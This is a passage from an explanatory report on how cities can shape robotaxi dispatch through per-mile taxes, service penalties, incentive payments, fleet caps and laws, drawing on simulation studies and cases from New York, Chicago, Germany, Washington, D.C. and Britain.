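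A regulator can estimate the harm from each mile, value bus passengers' time the same as riders' time, and revise the figures as traffic changes. But it may listen too much to the companies it deals with every week. NACTO recommends that an independent group of local people propose and assess prices. Vancouver set up a commission of 15 local leaders in 2017 to study road pricing, and the commission reported in 2018. Such a group can make the choice of weights more open, but elected officials still have to adopt them.

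Under a contract, a city pays for a service and sets its terms. NACTO says that Grand Rapids, Detroit, Jacksonville and Columbus gained control over procurement by funding their own driverless services, and that this helps align operators with local goals. A contract also makes a city's priorities explicit. If the city pays $3 for each ride in the outskirts and deducts 50 cents for each empty mile, it accepts up to six empty miles for one more ride. But the operator has little reason to care about anything the contract leaves out, and an operator that is profitable without public money can refuse to sign.

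## Penalties and payments that change the operator's best choice

Even if an operator refuses to sign a contract, a city with the power to fine or pay it can still change which dispatch plan earns the most. In this layered game, the city sets its terms first. The operator then chooses the fares and car positions that earn it the most under those terms (its best response). Travellers compare the fares and travel times with those of the subway or bus, and their choices determine what the operator earns. To predict a rule's effect, a city has to work backwards, first estimating how travellers would react to each of the operator's options and then working out which option the operator would choose.

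### A penalty in the operator's profit

The earlier fleet of 12 cars has ten in the centre and two in the outskirts, and those two serve 40% of the ten requests an hour there. If a ride earns $8 after costs in the centre and $10 in the outskirts, moving one car to the outskirts costs the operator $12 an hour, because it loses four centre rides worth $32 in total and gains two outskirts rides worth $20 in total.

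The city now sets a target of 60% and charges the operator φ dollars an hour times the shortfall, written as a fraction. Moving one more car to the outskirts closes the shortfall of 0.2, so the operator will move it if 0.2φ is more than $12, that is, if φ is above $60. If φ is $50, the operator leaves the car where it is and pays $10 an hour, but if φ is $70, it moves the car and pays nothing. If a city collects a lot of money from such a penalty, either the penalty is too low or the operator can't comply.

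Kügler, Schmidt and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand Operators with Fixed and Adaptive Penalties*, gave a simulated robotaxi operator penalties of this kind. At each step the operator earns

profit = Σ x·(p − c) − Σ y·c − Π

where x is the number of passenger trips between two regions, p is the fare, c is the cost of the drive, y is the number of empty trips and Π is the penalty. The researchers tested two penalties separately:

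- **Poor service:** Π = Σ φᵢ · max(0, s* − sᵢ), where sᵢ is the service rate in region i and s* is the target.
- **High fares:** Π = Σ φ · dᵢ · max(0, fᵢ − 1.2), where dᵢ is the number of travellers who get a quote in region i and fᵢ is the quoted fare divided by the usual one.

The simulation covers 12 regions of southern Manhattan from 3 p.m. to 9 p.m. on a day in September 2013, with trips based on taxi records. The operator has 850 cars that carry one passenger each. Its software learned to set fares and position empty cars through reinforcement learning. Travellers choose between a robotaxi and public transport, and give up on the robotaxi after waiting six minutes.

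### Gaming a service target

An operator can meet a badly designed target without serving anyone better. Suppose the city in the 12-car example measured the service rate against bookings. The operator could raise its fares in the outskirts until only six of the ten travellers booked. Its two cars there would still give four rides an hour, or 67% of bookings. The operator would meet the target without moving a car, and would earn more on each ride. If the city divided by all ten travellers instead, the higher fare would leave the rate at 40%.

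For this reason, Kügler and colleagues calculate the service rate as a share of all travel demand. The operator can then raise it only by carrying more people, which usually means lowering fares or adding cars.

A drawback of this measure is that it counts people who are happy to take the subway as part of the shortfall. This matters little in the simulation, where the travellers are the taxi riders in the records plus about a fifth more who might switch from public transport. As a result, about 83% of them choose a robotaxi at the usual fares. In a whole city, where most people travel by other means, a 60% target would make no sense. The city would have to estimate how many people might reasonably want a robotaxi, and the operator would have an incentive to argue for a low figure.

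The service penalty also depends on the percentage of riders missed, regardless of how many people want to travel. At a φ of $200, one more ride saves the operator $20 if ten people want to travel from a region in a three-minute step, but only $2 if a hundred do. This steers cars towards quiet regions, as a city worried about its outskirts might want, but gives the operator little reason to fix a shortage in a busy region, where many more people are affected.

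A limit on waiting times can also raise fares. *Regulating For-Hire Autonomous Vehicles for An Equitable Multimodal Transportation Network* (Gao and Li, 2023) modelled a robotaxi operator in San Francisco that had to keep the average wait in every zone below a maximum. As the limit tightened, the operator placed more idle cars in quiet zones and raised its average fare to recover some of the lost profit. Higher fares also make such a limit easier to meet, since fewer people book and more cars stay free.

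The gap narrowed between zones but widened between income groups. People with high incomes in remote zones benefited most, since they could afford the rides. Most of their poorer neighbours took public transport, walked or cycled. Beyond a certain point, a stricter limit increased total inequality.

### Fixed penalties on high fares

Without any penalty, the operator in the Manhattan simulation quoted 22% of travellers a fare more than 20% above the usual one. Kügler and colleagues tried three penalty levels:

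| Penalty level | Travellers quoted excessive fares | Trips served | Requests lost to long waits | Penalties paid | Operator's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 16,157 | 309 | – | $129,500 |
| $1 | 17% | 16,374 | 379 | $230 | $128,700 |
| $5 | 6% | 16,652 | 601 | $170 | $127,000 |
| $10 | 1% | 16,609 | 667 | $28 | $126,500 |

The highest penalty nearly eliminated excessive fares, and the operator paid only $28. If the usual fare is $9, quoting $11.70 instead of $10.80 brings in 90 cents more from a traveller who accepts. At the $10 penalty level, the higher quote costs the operator $1 for every traveller who sees it, including those who decline, which is more than the extra fare. The operator pays only 10 cents at the $1 level, which is often worthwhile.

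Lost requests more than doubled because lower fares attracted more riders than the fleet could reach in time. Lost requests were still only about 4% of robotaxi requests, and the fleet carried about 450 more people than before. Travellers as a whole gained about $6,700 in money and time combined.

The gains came mostly in the afternoon. After 7 p.m. the cars were already busy 97% of the time, and high fares had been limiting demand for them. With lower fares, more people waited or gave up, and travellers in several regions were worse off, often where service was already poor. A cap on rush-hour fares is therefore likely to make some riders wait longer.

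The results for the $1 and $5 penalties are less reliable than the result for the $10 penalty. Under each of the smaller penalties, software trained without a penalty earned slightly more than software trained with it, probably because heavy fines early in training had made the penalized software too cautious. An operator better at maximizing profit would therefore have kept more of its high fares. At $10, the software trained with the penalty earned more, so the fall to 1% is better evidence of what a profit-seeking operator would do.

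### Penalties that change by the hour

Poor service was harder to correct. Without a penalty, the fleet served 73% of all travellers on average, but about a quarter of the regions, mostly southern ones with little demand, were below the 60% target at any given time.

Kügler and colleagues compared fixed penalties with adaptive ones. In the adaptive version, a second learning program acts as the regulator. Once an hour it looks at recent service rates and sets a penalty level of up to $200 for each region. The two programs train together, so each learns to respond to the other. The regulator's score, which it tries to bring as close to zero as possible, is

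−Σ (shortfall ÷ target + λ · penalty level ÷ 200)

summed over all regions and steps. The weight λ sets how much the regulator dislikes high penalties. The score uses the penalty level instead of the money collected because an operator that complies pays nothing, however high the level.

| λ | Average adaptive penalty | Score, adaptive | Score, fixed at the same average | Score, no penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
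| 1 | $4 | −184 | −184 | −164 |
| 0.1 | $22 | −124 | −147 | −164 |
| 0.05 | $47 | −119 | −133 | −164 |
| 0.01 | $177 | −96 | −98 | −164 |

The adaptive penalty's largest improvement over a fixed penalty of the same average size was 15.6%, at a λ of 0.1. The formula implies that the average region was 6.8 percentage points short of the service target with no penalty, 5.5 with the fixed penalty and 4.5 with the adaptive one. At the highest λ, the regulator would have done best to impose no penalty. At the lowest, a fixed penalty of $200 scored −95, slightly better than the adaptive one. Adjusting the penalty is therefore worthwhile mainly for a city that wants better service but is reluctant to impose high penalties.

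The comparison may also favour the adaptive version because the researchers selected the trained software differently. For the fixed penalties, they kept the software that earned the operator the most, and for the adaptive ones, they kept the pair of programs whose regulator's score was best. This may explain part of the better service under the adaptive penalty and part of the difference in the operator's profit, which was $124,000 under the adaptive penalty and $127,500 under the fixed one.

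Even the strongest adaptive penalties left 16% of regions below the target. These penalties reduced the operator's profit by about $12,100, or 9%, and most of that was the penalties it paid. Afternoon service improved because the operator had idle cars to send south. It had almost none in the evening, when in one typical run it sent a net of only eight more cars to the southern regions. Two of those regions gained while a third lost. The regulator learned to set its lowest penalties in the evening, since higher ones achieved little.

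Raising the target from 70% to 80% didn't help either. When the researchers tried it, the operator paid more than twice as much in penalties and served slightly fewer people.

Increasing the fleet from 850 to 1,250 cars cut the share of regions below the target from 19% to 9% and raised the operator's profit by $3,200. That is $8 for each extra car over six hours, and the profit formula leaves out the cost of owning a car, so an operator that had to buy the cars would probably not add them. The penalties changed where cars went, but the evening shortage came from the size of the fleet, which the simulated operator did not choose.

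A real operator does choose its fleet size, so it could exploit an adaptive regulator. If the regulator lowers its penalties whenever the fleet is too busy to comply, an operator can reduce its penalties by running a smaller fleet. In *Dynamic multi-agent deep reinforcement learning-based pricing and incentivization approach*, Kadem, Ameli and colleagues (2026) similarly warn that an operator could anticipate and exploit the authority's next move if it knows the public incentive scheme and can change its fares more often than the authority can change its incentives. Checking service every hour gives an operator less time to do this than checking every three hours, and hourly updates also gave the better score in Manhattan, at −124 compared with −138.

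Kügler and colleagues simulated only one operator. They took travel times from the taxi records, so extra cars and empty trips don't slow traffic in the simulation. Under the $22 adaptive penalty, the fleet made 11% more rebalancing trips, and a city would have to weigh the traffic from those trips against the better service.

### Paying operators to keep to a plan

A city that can't fine an operator may be able to pay it. *K-Implementation* (Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2011) studies how little someone can pay to get a desired outcome in a game. This person can't change the rules, forbid any action or collect money, but can make credible promises to pay, which may depend on what every player does.

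Promising a payment can sometimes change people's choices without anyone having to pay it. In one example, two users each choose between a fast and a slow machine. A user alone on the fast machine gets 6, and a user alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same machine, each gets half of what a lone user would get. Someone who wants them to use different machines promises the first user 10 if both choose the fast machine, and the second user 10 if both choose the slow one. The first user then does best on the fast machine and the second on the slow one, whatever the other does. Since they choose different machines, neither payment is owed.

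This costs nothing because neither user would want to leave the arrangement once they were in it. In general, the smallest total payment that secures a plan z is

k(z) = Σ [ the most player i could earn while the others keep to z − what player i earns under z ]

Suppose a city has a robotaxi operator and a bus agency. It wants fewer robotaxis at rush hour and frequent buses. The invented profits below are in thousands of dollars a day, with the operator's first:

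| | Frequent buses | Infrequent buses |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer robotaxis | 50, 20 | 58, 26 |
| More robotaxis | 62, 12 | 75, 21 |

Left alone, the operator runs more cars and the agency runs infrequent buses. If both kept to the city's plan, the operator could gain $12,000 a day by adding cars, and the agency could gain $6,000 a day by cutting buses. The city therefore has to pay them a total of $18,000 a day to keep to the plan.

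The city also has to promise more than it expects to pay. If the agency cut its buses, the operator would gain 17 by adding cars, so the city promises it slightly more than 17 for not adding them in that case. Likewise, it promises the agency slightly more than 9 for running frequent buses if the operator adds cars. Each then does best by following the plan, whatever it expects the other to do, so the city pays only the 12 and the 6.

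The operator ends up with 62, down from 75 without intervention. It would probably oppose the scheme, even though the city never fines it, because the payment doesn't cover what it loses to the frequent buses. If the city could impose fines, it could fine the operator 12 for adding cars while the buses were frequent, and promise or threaten the same amounts in the other cases. The operator would make the same choice but end up with only 50, and the city would save $12,000 a day.

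### The payment in Manhattan

*Implementation-Based Incentive Design for Autonomous Mobility-on-Demand and Transit Systems* (Li, Zhang and Zardini, 2026) calculates this payment for a model of Manhattan with a robotaxi fleet and the subway. The model uses 15,364 taxi trips from a morning peak in May 2024. The robotaxi operator sets fares, routes and the movement of empty cars to maximise profit. The subway agency sets train frequencies at a fixed $3 fare, and its objective can also give extra credit for each passenger. Travellers choose between robotaxis and the subway.

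The calculation has three parts:

1. Find the plan with a low social cost, which here means everyone's time on the roads, subway passengers' time and both services' running costs.
2. Hold the subway to that plan and find the most the robotaxi operator could earn.
3. Hold the robotaxis to the plan and find the best the subway agency could do by its own objective.

The gains in the second and third parts add up to the payment. The usual approach is to test many possible rules and predict how the operators would settle under each. That requires the operators to guess each other's behaviour correctly, and they might settle on any of several outcomes. With the payment, each operator only has to know its own interests.

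If both operators left the plan, each choosing what would serve it best if the other kept to it, social cost would rise by 6% to 7% in light traffic and 34% in heavy traffic. These figures don't forecast what would happen in an unregulated city, where each operator would then adjust to the other's change. When the subway kept its existing timetable and the robotaxi operator responded to it, social cost was more than 50% above the plan's at every traffic level. Much of that excess probably comes from the timetable, since the robotaxi operator pursues profit in both comparisons.

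The payment fell and then rose as traffic grew. It was $40,900 with other traffic at a tenth of road capacity, $36,300 at half and $44,500 at full capacity. That is $2.40 to $2.90 for each trip in the model. The robotaxi operator received about three quarters or more of the payment.

The operator would depart from the plan for different reasons at each end of the U. On empty roads, robotaxis are much faster than the subway, so the plan assigns them many riders, but the operator would rather charge more and carry fewer. On crowded roads, the plan restricts robotaxis, but the operator wants more riders because it doesn't bear the delay to other traffic. Between these extremes, the operator's high fares partly substitute for a congestion charge, which probably explains why the payment is lowest there.

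The subway agency would also depart from the plan in both directions, running more trains in light traffic to keep its passengers and too few in heavy traffic. An extra train shortens the wait for every passenger, but the agency benefits only from the passengers it gains or keeps.

Getting close to the lowest possible social cost is expensive. These are the figures for light traffic:

| Social cost above the lowest possible | Total payment | Journeys with a fare below zero |
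|---|---|---|
| 20.6% | $39,500 | 0% |
| 8.3% | $34,200 | 0% |
| 3.5% | $40,900 | 0% |
| 1.0% | $82,500 | 13% |
| 0.2% | $163,900 | 49% |

In the last row, the operator would have to pay people to ride on about half of the journeys (pairs of start and end points), and the city would have to make up the lost revenue. In heavy traffic the increase was much smaller, from $44,500 for a plan 2.3% above the lowest cost to $60,400 for one 0.2% above it. The first row also shows that a less ambitious plan can cost more, because it may be further from what the operators want.

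These payments transfer money without using time or fuel, so a high payment isn't in itself a loss to society. But the city has to raise the money, and in light traffic it would have to pay four times as much to reduce social cost from 3.5% to 0.2% above the minimum.

The U shape persisted when the researchers doubled the operator's cost per kilometre, and when they gave subway passengers up to five routes instead of one. The dollar amounts are less certain. The researchers proved that the best profits they found for the operator were within 6% of the true maximum, but the payment is the difference between two profits, so a small error in either can be a large share of the payment. They also left out the 23% of taxi trips for which the subway was no use. In the model, travellers can't drive, walk or cycle instead, and other traffic stays the same however fast the roads become. A denser fleet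 also doesn't shorten pickups, which removes one reason a city might want more robotaxis.

### What the city needs to know

Each kind of intervention requires different information, and the operator can respond to each in its own way:

| Instrument | What the city needs to set it | What the city has to check | Likely response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax per mile | The external cost of a mile, by place and time | Miles driven, by place and time | Less driving, higher fares |
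| Fleet cap | How many robotaxis the streets can take | The number of cars | Cars kept where they earn most, higher fares |
| Service minimum with a penalty | Demand in each district and how many cars the operator can spare | Trips served in each district | More cars or lower fares, or payment of the penalty |
| Public transport subsidy | Who needs help and where | Who uses it | New fares, fewer idle cars |
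| Payment for a chosen plan | The best plan, and the most each operator could earn by leaving it | Robotaxis on each road, trips and train frequencies | Exaggerated claims about lost profit |

The main advantage of a tax is that the city doesn't need to know the operator's profits. A tax per mile works better than a tax per trip because a per-trip tax, like the fare-based fees that NACTO criticises, doesn't cover empty driving.

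A fleet cap is the easiest to check, but it limits only the number of cars. *Where Should Robotaxis Operate?* (2026) finds that a cap can limit an operator's maximum profit. An operator short of cars has more reason to neglect the outskirts, so a cap makes a service minimum harder to meet. *Regulating TNCs* (2019), which models human-driven services, finds that a cap hurts drivers because the company can pay them less when it needs fewer of them. A robotaxi operator has no drivers, so riders would probably bear more of the effect.

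Subsidies can reach people whom a service minimum misses. Gao and Li also modelled a tax on each robotaxi ride that paid for cheaper public transport for people with low incomes in remote zones. A small tax could fund a fairly large discount because few people qualified. The operator raised its fares and kept fewer idle cars, but it removed few from remote zones. Over part of the range they tested, the subsidy narrowed the gaps between zones and between income groups. A city has to know passengers' incomes to run such a scheme, but a service minimum doesn't require that information.

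The public cost can be substantial. Kadem and colleagues simulated a three-hour morning peak in which a learning authority discounted public transport while a ride-sharing company with human drivers learned to set its fares. The authority lost between $5,163 and $7,827, depending on whether it aimed to reduce emissions, travel costs or inequality. These losses are net of extra fare revenue and the value of lower emissions, but exclude travellers' savings, which were 13% to 17% of their total travel costs. The company earned about as much as it had with fixed fares and no discounts, so the researchers suggest taxing it to recover some of the money.

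The payment for a chosen plan needs the most information. Li, Zhang and Zardini propose that the city check robotaxi movements against vehicle trajectories and use trip records and published timetables for the rest. If the city can see only totals, such as the fleet's hours and miles, the payment still works but may be higher than necessary. The city also needs to know what the operator could earn under other plans. An operator has no reason to reveal this honestly, so the city may have to infer it from the fleet's behavior.

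If a tax per mile is 10% too low, the operator usually drives somewhat more than the city would like, but a small error in a payment can defeat the whole plan. In the invented example with the bus agency, suppose the operator could gain 14 by adding cars, but the city believes the figure is 12. The operator then turns down the payment and adds all the cars. The city could offer 20 to be safe, but it would then pay 6 more than necessary every day.

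Combining instruments may solve some of these problems. A penalty on high fares might stop an operator from raising fares in exchange for serving remote zones, as the operator did in Gao and Li's model. Kügler and colleagues tested their two penalties only separately and with a fixed number of cars, so it is uncertain whether an operator facing both would improve its service or reduce its fleet.

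## Laws, permits and charges that reach dispatch

Outside a simulation, a city can use only the powers the law gives it. Few transport laws mention a dispatch objective, and most of the laws now in force were written when every taxi had a driver. They affect dispatch by changing which decisions are profitable.

| Legal tool | Decision it mainly affects | Main case | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
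| Charge per trip | Price | New York | Fewer trips, no measurable change in traffic speeds |
| Lower charge for shared trips | Pooling | Chicago, San Francisco | More shared requests in Chicago |
| Cap on empty time | Rebalancing | New York | A court annulled it before it began |
| Pooling quota | Pooling | Germany | In the law since 2021, effect unknown |
| Charge per mile, fleet cap, duty to serve every district | Rebalancing | Washington, D.C. | A committee rejected the bill in November 2026 |
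| Kerb rules | Rebalancing | San Francisco | Robotaxis may wait where other cars may park |
| Public contract | Whatever the contract names | On-demand public transport | Depends on the terms |

### New York's charges per trip

Since 2019, New York State has charged $2.75 for each ride-hail trip that starts in, ends in or passes through Manhattan below 96th Street. The charge is $2.50 for a taxi trip and 75 cents for each rider in a pooled car (New York State Senate, *Imposition of tax*, 2018).

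The surcharge doesn't depend on the length of the trip or how far the car drove empty beforehand, so an operator can't reduce it by parking idle cars. It can reduce it by pooling, since two strangers who share a ride pay $1.50 between them instead of $5.50. It can also avoid the surcharge by routing cars around the zone. If driving costs 60 cents a mile, a detour of up to about 4.6 miles costs less than the surcharge, leaving aside the rider's time. Such detours would slightly reduce traffic in Manhattan but add more driving elsewhere.

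NYU Tandon's *NYC's ride-hailing fee failed to ease Manhattan traffic* summarises an evaluation by Yanchao Li and Daniel Vignon, who compared areas inside and outside the zone before and after the surcharge began. Taxi and ride-hail trips fell by 11%, but traffic speeds hardly changed. Vignon's explanation is that these cars are not the main cause of congestion. Alternatively, private drivers may have taken the space, or the ride-hail cars may have stayed on the road with fewer passengers. A charge per trip gives a driver waiting for work no reason to go home, but a robotaxi operator, which pays for every mile, might withdraw some cars.

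Trips hardly fell in richer areas but fell sharply in poorer ones, even though these often had fewer alternatives. Vignon thinks the city as a whole was probably worse off in the short term, not counting any benefits from spending the revenue.

In January 2025 New York added a toll for the area of Manhattan below 60th Street. Uber charges its riders $1.50 a trip for it, on top of the state surcharge. Together the two charges now come to $4.25 for a solo rider and $2.25 for a pooled rider. Sharing still saves $2, but the pooled rider's charges have tripled. Requests for shared rides in the toll zone fell sharply in early 2025. They were also falling in the rest of Manhattan, so it is hard to say how much of the drop the toll caused.

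### Solo and shared rates in Chicago and San Francisco

Chicago set out to change how people ride as well as how often. When the City of Chicago (2019) proposed its new tax, it said that it wanted to encourage shared rides. These are the charges for a weekday trip to or from downtown between 6 a.m. and 10 p.m.:

| From | Solo trip | Shared trip | Saving from sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2020 | $0.72 | $0.72 | none |
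| January 2020 | $3.00 | $1.25 | $1.75 |
| January 2025 | $2.75 | $1.25 | $1.50 |

Liang, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *The Short-term Impact of Congestion Taxes on Ridesourcing Demand and Traffic Congestion*, measured how trips changed in the first two months, before the pandemic. They compared the change around 6 January 2020 with the change around the same date a year earlier, to allow for the usual winter pattern. Solo trips downtown fell by 14.7%, requests to share rose by 30.3%, and trips the software matched rose by 21.2%.

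The rise in sharing looks smaller in absolute numbers. Shared requests made up only about 8% of downtown trips before the tax, and their number had fallen by more than half in a year. The increase therefore replaced fewer than a fifth of the lost solo trips, and total trips fell by 10.6%.

Traffic speeds did not change significantly. The estimate is a rise of 0.8%, with a margin of error from a fall of 0.6% to a rise of 2.2%. If ride-hail cars made up a fifth of downtown traffic, removing a tenth of them would take about 2% of cars off the road. By the Bureau of Public Roads formula, a street at capacity would then be about 1% faster. The study could easily have missed a gain that small, but it can rule out a large one, at least over two winter months.

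The tax reduced short trips most, as expected of a flat charge, since an extra $2.28 adds 28% to an $8 fare and 8% to a $30 one. People can often walk or take a bus for short trips, but those trips also involve the least driving.

Chicago has since changed the tax twice. In 2025 the city extended the solo surcharge to all seven days but still charged the shared-trip surcharge only on weekdays (City of Chicago, *Transportation Network Provider (TNP) Trip Taxes & Fees*, 2024). Riders then saved more by sharing at the weekend ($2.10) than on a weekday ($1.50), which is a strange incentive if the aim is to relieve rush-hour traffic. In January 2026 the city replaced the downtown zone with two larger areas. The surcharges are $1.50 for a solo ride and 60 cents for a shared one on weekdays (EY, *Chicago FY26 budget bill increases various taxes*, 2026). The main zone runs along the lake from Foster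 Avenue to 31st Street, and a separate one lies on the South Side (Axios, *New Uber fees and other Chicago hikes in 2026*, 2026). There seems to be no sound evaluation of either change.

EY describes the surcharge as applying to rides that "transportation network drivers" provide. A city whose tax has similar wording would need to check that the tax covers driverless cars.

San Francisco taxes the fare instead. Smith and Wansley put the tax at up to 3.25% for a solo ride in a petrol car and 1.5% for a rider who asks to share. On a $20 fare, sharing saves at most 35 cents in tax, which is unlikely to persuade many people to accept a detour. Rides in electric cars also pay 1.5%, shared or not, so the tax gives an all-electric fleet such as Waymo's no reason to offer pooling and its riders no reason to share. The tax began in January 2020, and no published evaluation seems to separate its effect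 from the pandemic's.

### New York's cap on empty time

New York City also tried to limit empty driving directly. In August 2019 its Taxi and Limousine Commission adopted a rule for the large ride-hail companies. From February 2020, a company's cars could be without a passenger for no more than 36% of the time they spent in Manhattan below 96th Street, and the limit was to fall to 31% that August. City officials put the actual share at 41% when they announced the rule, according to NBC New York.

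At 41%, a company's cars spend 41 of every 100 hours empty and 59 with passengers. To carry the same passengers and meet the 31% limit, they could spend only 26.5 hours empty. A drop of ten percentage points therefore requires cutting empty hours by about a third.

The cap never took effect. In December 2019 the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, annulled it as arbitrary in *Tri-City, LLC v New York City Taxi & Limousine Commn* (2019). Two of the court's reasons matter for anyone drafting a similar rule.

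One concerned the definition of cruising. The commission counted the drive to a pickup as cruising, but when it explained the rule, it blamed congestion on the eight minutes or so that drivers spend waiting for their next trip. Judge Lyle Frank also pointed out that if time spent driving to a rider counts against the company, it has a reason to avoid sending cars to riders deep inside the zone. Waits there would then probably rise by more than the 13% the commission expected.

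The judge also objected that the limit did not come out of the commission's analysis. The commission had studied limits of 31%, 26% and 21% but could not explain where these came from, and it chose 31% because that would have "meaningful results" without hurting the companies too much. It had also withheld its economic modelling from the companies, and one key assumption in the modelling came from a conversation with Uber's chief economist, who disputed the commission's use of it.

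The judge rejected the companies' broader arguments that state law barred the city from making such a rule and that the council had given the commission too much power. The ruling therefore leaves room for a cap with a better definition and better evidence. The city said at the time that it would keep pressing for one.

A new definition would have its own loopholes. If the drive to a pickup didn't count as cruising, the software could exempt a cruising car by assigning it a rider across town. If it did count, the company could still improve its percentage by carrying passengers more slowly. The cap also applied only below 96th Street, so a robotaxi fleet could wait at 97th. Human drivers are harder to reposition. Gizmodo Australia reported that Uber and Lyft had prepared for the cap by locking drivers out of their apps at certain times or in certain areas.

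New York also discourages empty driving through a rule on driver pay. The R Street Institute, a think tank critical of the rule, explains that it lets companies with fewer empty trips and more shared ones pay their drivers less per trip. This rewards efficient dispatch without a cap. The rule would not affect a robotaxi company, which has no drivers to pay.

### Germany's pooling quota

German law goes further than discounting shared rides. A 2021 reform of the Passenger Transport Act created a licence for commercial services that pool passengers on demand. In urban and suburban areas, the licensing authority must set a quota for the share of bookings that a company has to pool within a given area and period. It must also set minimum fares clearly above those of local public transport. The minimum fares address a problem that the quota does not, since a full pooled car does little to reduce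 traffic if its passengers would otherwise have taken the bus.

No sound evaluation of the quotas seems to exist. In the Chicago simulation by Shen and colleagues, a 70% quota would have allowed simple batching but banned the two methods that looked ahead and saved more driving. A company close to its quota late in the month would also have a reason to accept poor matches, such as two riders who share a car for three streets. A minimum for passenger miles per vehicle mile, including empty miles, would be closer to what a city wants, but it would need better records.

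### The bill in Washington, D.C.

The most detailed recent attempt to regulate a robotaxi fleet's operations failed on 12 November 2026, when a committee of the District of Columbia's council voted it down, as Bash (2026), in *Legislation to bring autonomous vehicles to DC fails*, reports. Without it, the capital has no law that would allow driverless taxis. Rogers (2026), in *DC Bill Ties Robotaxis to Rideshare Drivers’ Right to Organize*, describes the version that the committee's chairman had presented two days earlier. Three of its terms would have affected dispatch:

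- Operators would pay 7.5 cents for each mile.
- Each could run at most 200 cars, with 800 in the whole city.
- Each would have to rebalance its cars across all eight wards according to demand, to avoid unequal waits.

An earlier draft set the mileage charge at 15 cents to stop empty cars from circling, according to Axios' *Future of Mobility* (2026). Unlike New York's surcharge, a charge per mile applies to empty driving. But both rates were low. In the earlier example of an operator deciding whether to move an empty car one mile, the charge had to exceed 20 cents before the car stayed parked. On an average Californian robotaxi trip, which involves 6.3 miles of driving, the lower rate would add up to 47 cents.

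The cap would have made the duty to serve every ward harder to meet. Rogers estimates that a third or more of a fleet is charging, being cleaned or under repair at any time. That leaves about 130 cars, or 16 for each ward if the operator spread them evenly. The phrase "based on demand" would have let the operator spread them unevenly, and demand is usually measured by past trips, which are few where cars are few. The bill's stated aim of avoiding unequal waits might have supported a stricter reading, but the operator and the city would have had to argue over that.

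### Who has the power in the United States

American law divides the regulation of robotaxis among three levels of government, and none is clearly responsible for dispatch. The federal government regulates the car through the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which can investigate defects, order recalls and set safety standards. For a robotaxi, a recall often means a software update, so the agency can change how the fleet drives. It has no comparable power over how many empty miles the fleet drives or which district has the longest waits. In July 2026, NHTSA's administrator told robotaxi companies to explain how they would stop blocking emergency crews, Axios reports. Congress had still not passed a law on automated vehicles by then.

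States decide whether a company may carry passengers. Arizona applies its ride-hailing law to robotaxis, except the parts that make sense only for a human driver. The company must show the fare before the ride and send a receipt afterwards. The law covers rider safety and has little on traffic.

In California, as Smith and Wansley explain, the Department of Motor Vehicles decides whether the cars are safe enough to test or deploy, and the California Public Utilities Commission then decides whether the company may charge for rides. The commission requires a passenger safety plan and detailed trip records. It also approves the area in which the company operates, which sets an outer limit on where the software can send cars. This approval does not require the company to serve every district in the area, and neither agency's permit sets a service rate or a limit on empty miles.

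The strongest state controls over dispatch have so far come from safety powers. In 2023 the motor vehicle department made Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, halve its fleet after a crash with a fire engine. In November 2026 the department banned Waymo from freeways, so the software could no longer choose the fastest route for many trips. Both orders changed wait times and empty miles across a city, but the department could not have issued them for the purpose of reducing either.

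A Californian city has less power. San Francisco needed the state legislature's permission before it could tax robotaxi and ride-hail trips. Police had no explicit way to cite the company when a driverless car broke a traffic rule until a 2024 law gave them one. In July 2026 the city's mayor, Daniel Lurie, backed a bill in Congress on how robotaxis behave around emergency crews, according to *San Francisco is taking its Waymo worries to Washington* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Lurie had welcomed Waymo as good for the city's economy, so his appeal to Congress suggests the city can do little alone.

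Cities do keep control over land. NACTO advises them to use their approval of charging depots to obtain data from the companies. Depot locations also affect how far cars drive empty. If a city allows depots only on its edge, five miles from where most trips begin, a car drives ten empty miles each time it returns to charge.

Elsewhere the rules are unsettled. Axios reports that bills on automated vehicles, many opposed by unions, have failed in Illinois, Maryland, Virginia and several other states, and that Minneapolis, Portland and New Orleans are drafting their own rules. Uber is lobbying for laws that would require a network to use both robotaxis and human drivers, which would suit Uber because it already has the drivers. Such a law would constrain dispatch, because the software could no longer assign every trip to the cheapest car.

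### Local consent in Britain

Local authorities in Britain can block a permit for a driverless taxi service, a power that San Francisco lacks. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a company can apply to the national government for a permit to carry passengers in driverless vehicles, which exempts it from the separate laws on taxis, private hire cars and buses. If the service resembles a taxi or private hire service, the government can't grant the permit without the consent of the local licensing authority, which in London is Transport for London.

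A veto gives the authority bargaining power, though it doesn't itself set dispatch rules. The authority could, for instance, refuse consent until the company promises to serve the outer boroughs. Its position is strongest before the service starts, because once thousands of people depend on the cars, refusing to renew a permit over longer waits in one district would be a drastic step. The veto is also poorly suited to large cities outside London, where licensing can be divided among several authorities. Greater Manchester has ten, and a service that covers all of it would need the consent of every one.

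### What a contract can enforce

A public transport authority that pays for a service can write its aims into the terms. German law has a separate category for this kind of on-demand transport, in which vehicles have no fixed route but run between defined stops, within a defined area and defined hours. Fares and conditions must follow the authority's requirements. The authority's terms therefore determine coverage, which commercial operators usually decide for themselves.

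Limits on waits and detours need more care, because an operator can meet them by refusing riders. Suppose an authority pays for evening rides in the outskirts and requires the operator to pick up 90% of passengers within 20 minutes. Out of 100 people who request a ride, the operator picks up 70 on time and 20 late, and turns 10 away. Its score is 70 out of 90, or 78%. If it also turns away the 20 it would have picked up late, its score rises to 100%, even though 20 fewer people get a ride. The contract should therefore count refusals as failures, which gives 70% in both cases.

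The payment must also exceed what the extra rides cost the operator. In the earlier 12-car example, moving one car to the outskirts cost the operator $12 an hour and provided two more rides, so a payment of more than $6 a ride would be enough. If the operator still misses the target, the authority can withhold money or end the contract, though it may not be able to end the contract if there is no other bidder. It usually can't make the operator buy more cars or reveal how its software chose between two passengers, unless the authority asked for those powers at the start.

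### Rules on outcomes and rules on the algorithm

New York's cap, Germany's quotas and a limit on waits all regulate outcomes and let the operator decide how to achieve them. A city could instead regulate the software, for example by requiring the dispatch objective to count each mile at 50 cents, or by forbidding the software to use a rider's home address when it sets a fare.

Supporters of outcome rules can argue that a required weight guarantees little. In the example of the two riders at the station, an operator that added the required 50 cents a mile to its profit formula would still send separate cars. It could also double every other weight, which would halve the relative effect of the one fixed by law. A learned policy may have no such weight to inspect, and the next update may replace the policy. Limits on miles or waits would still apply in all these cases.

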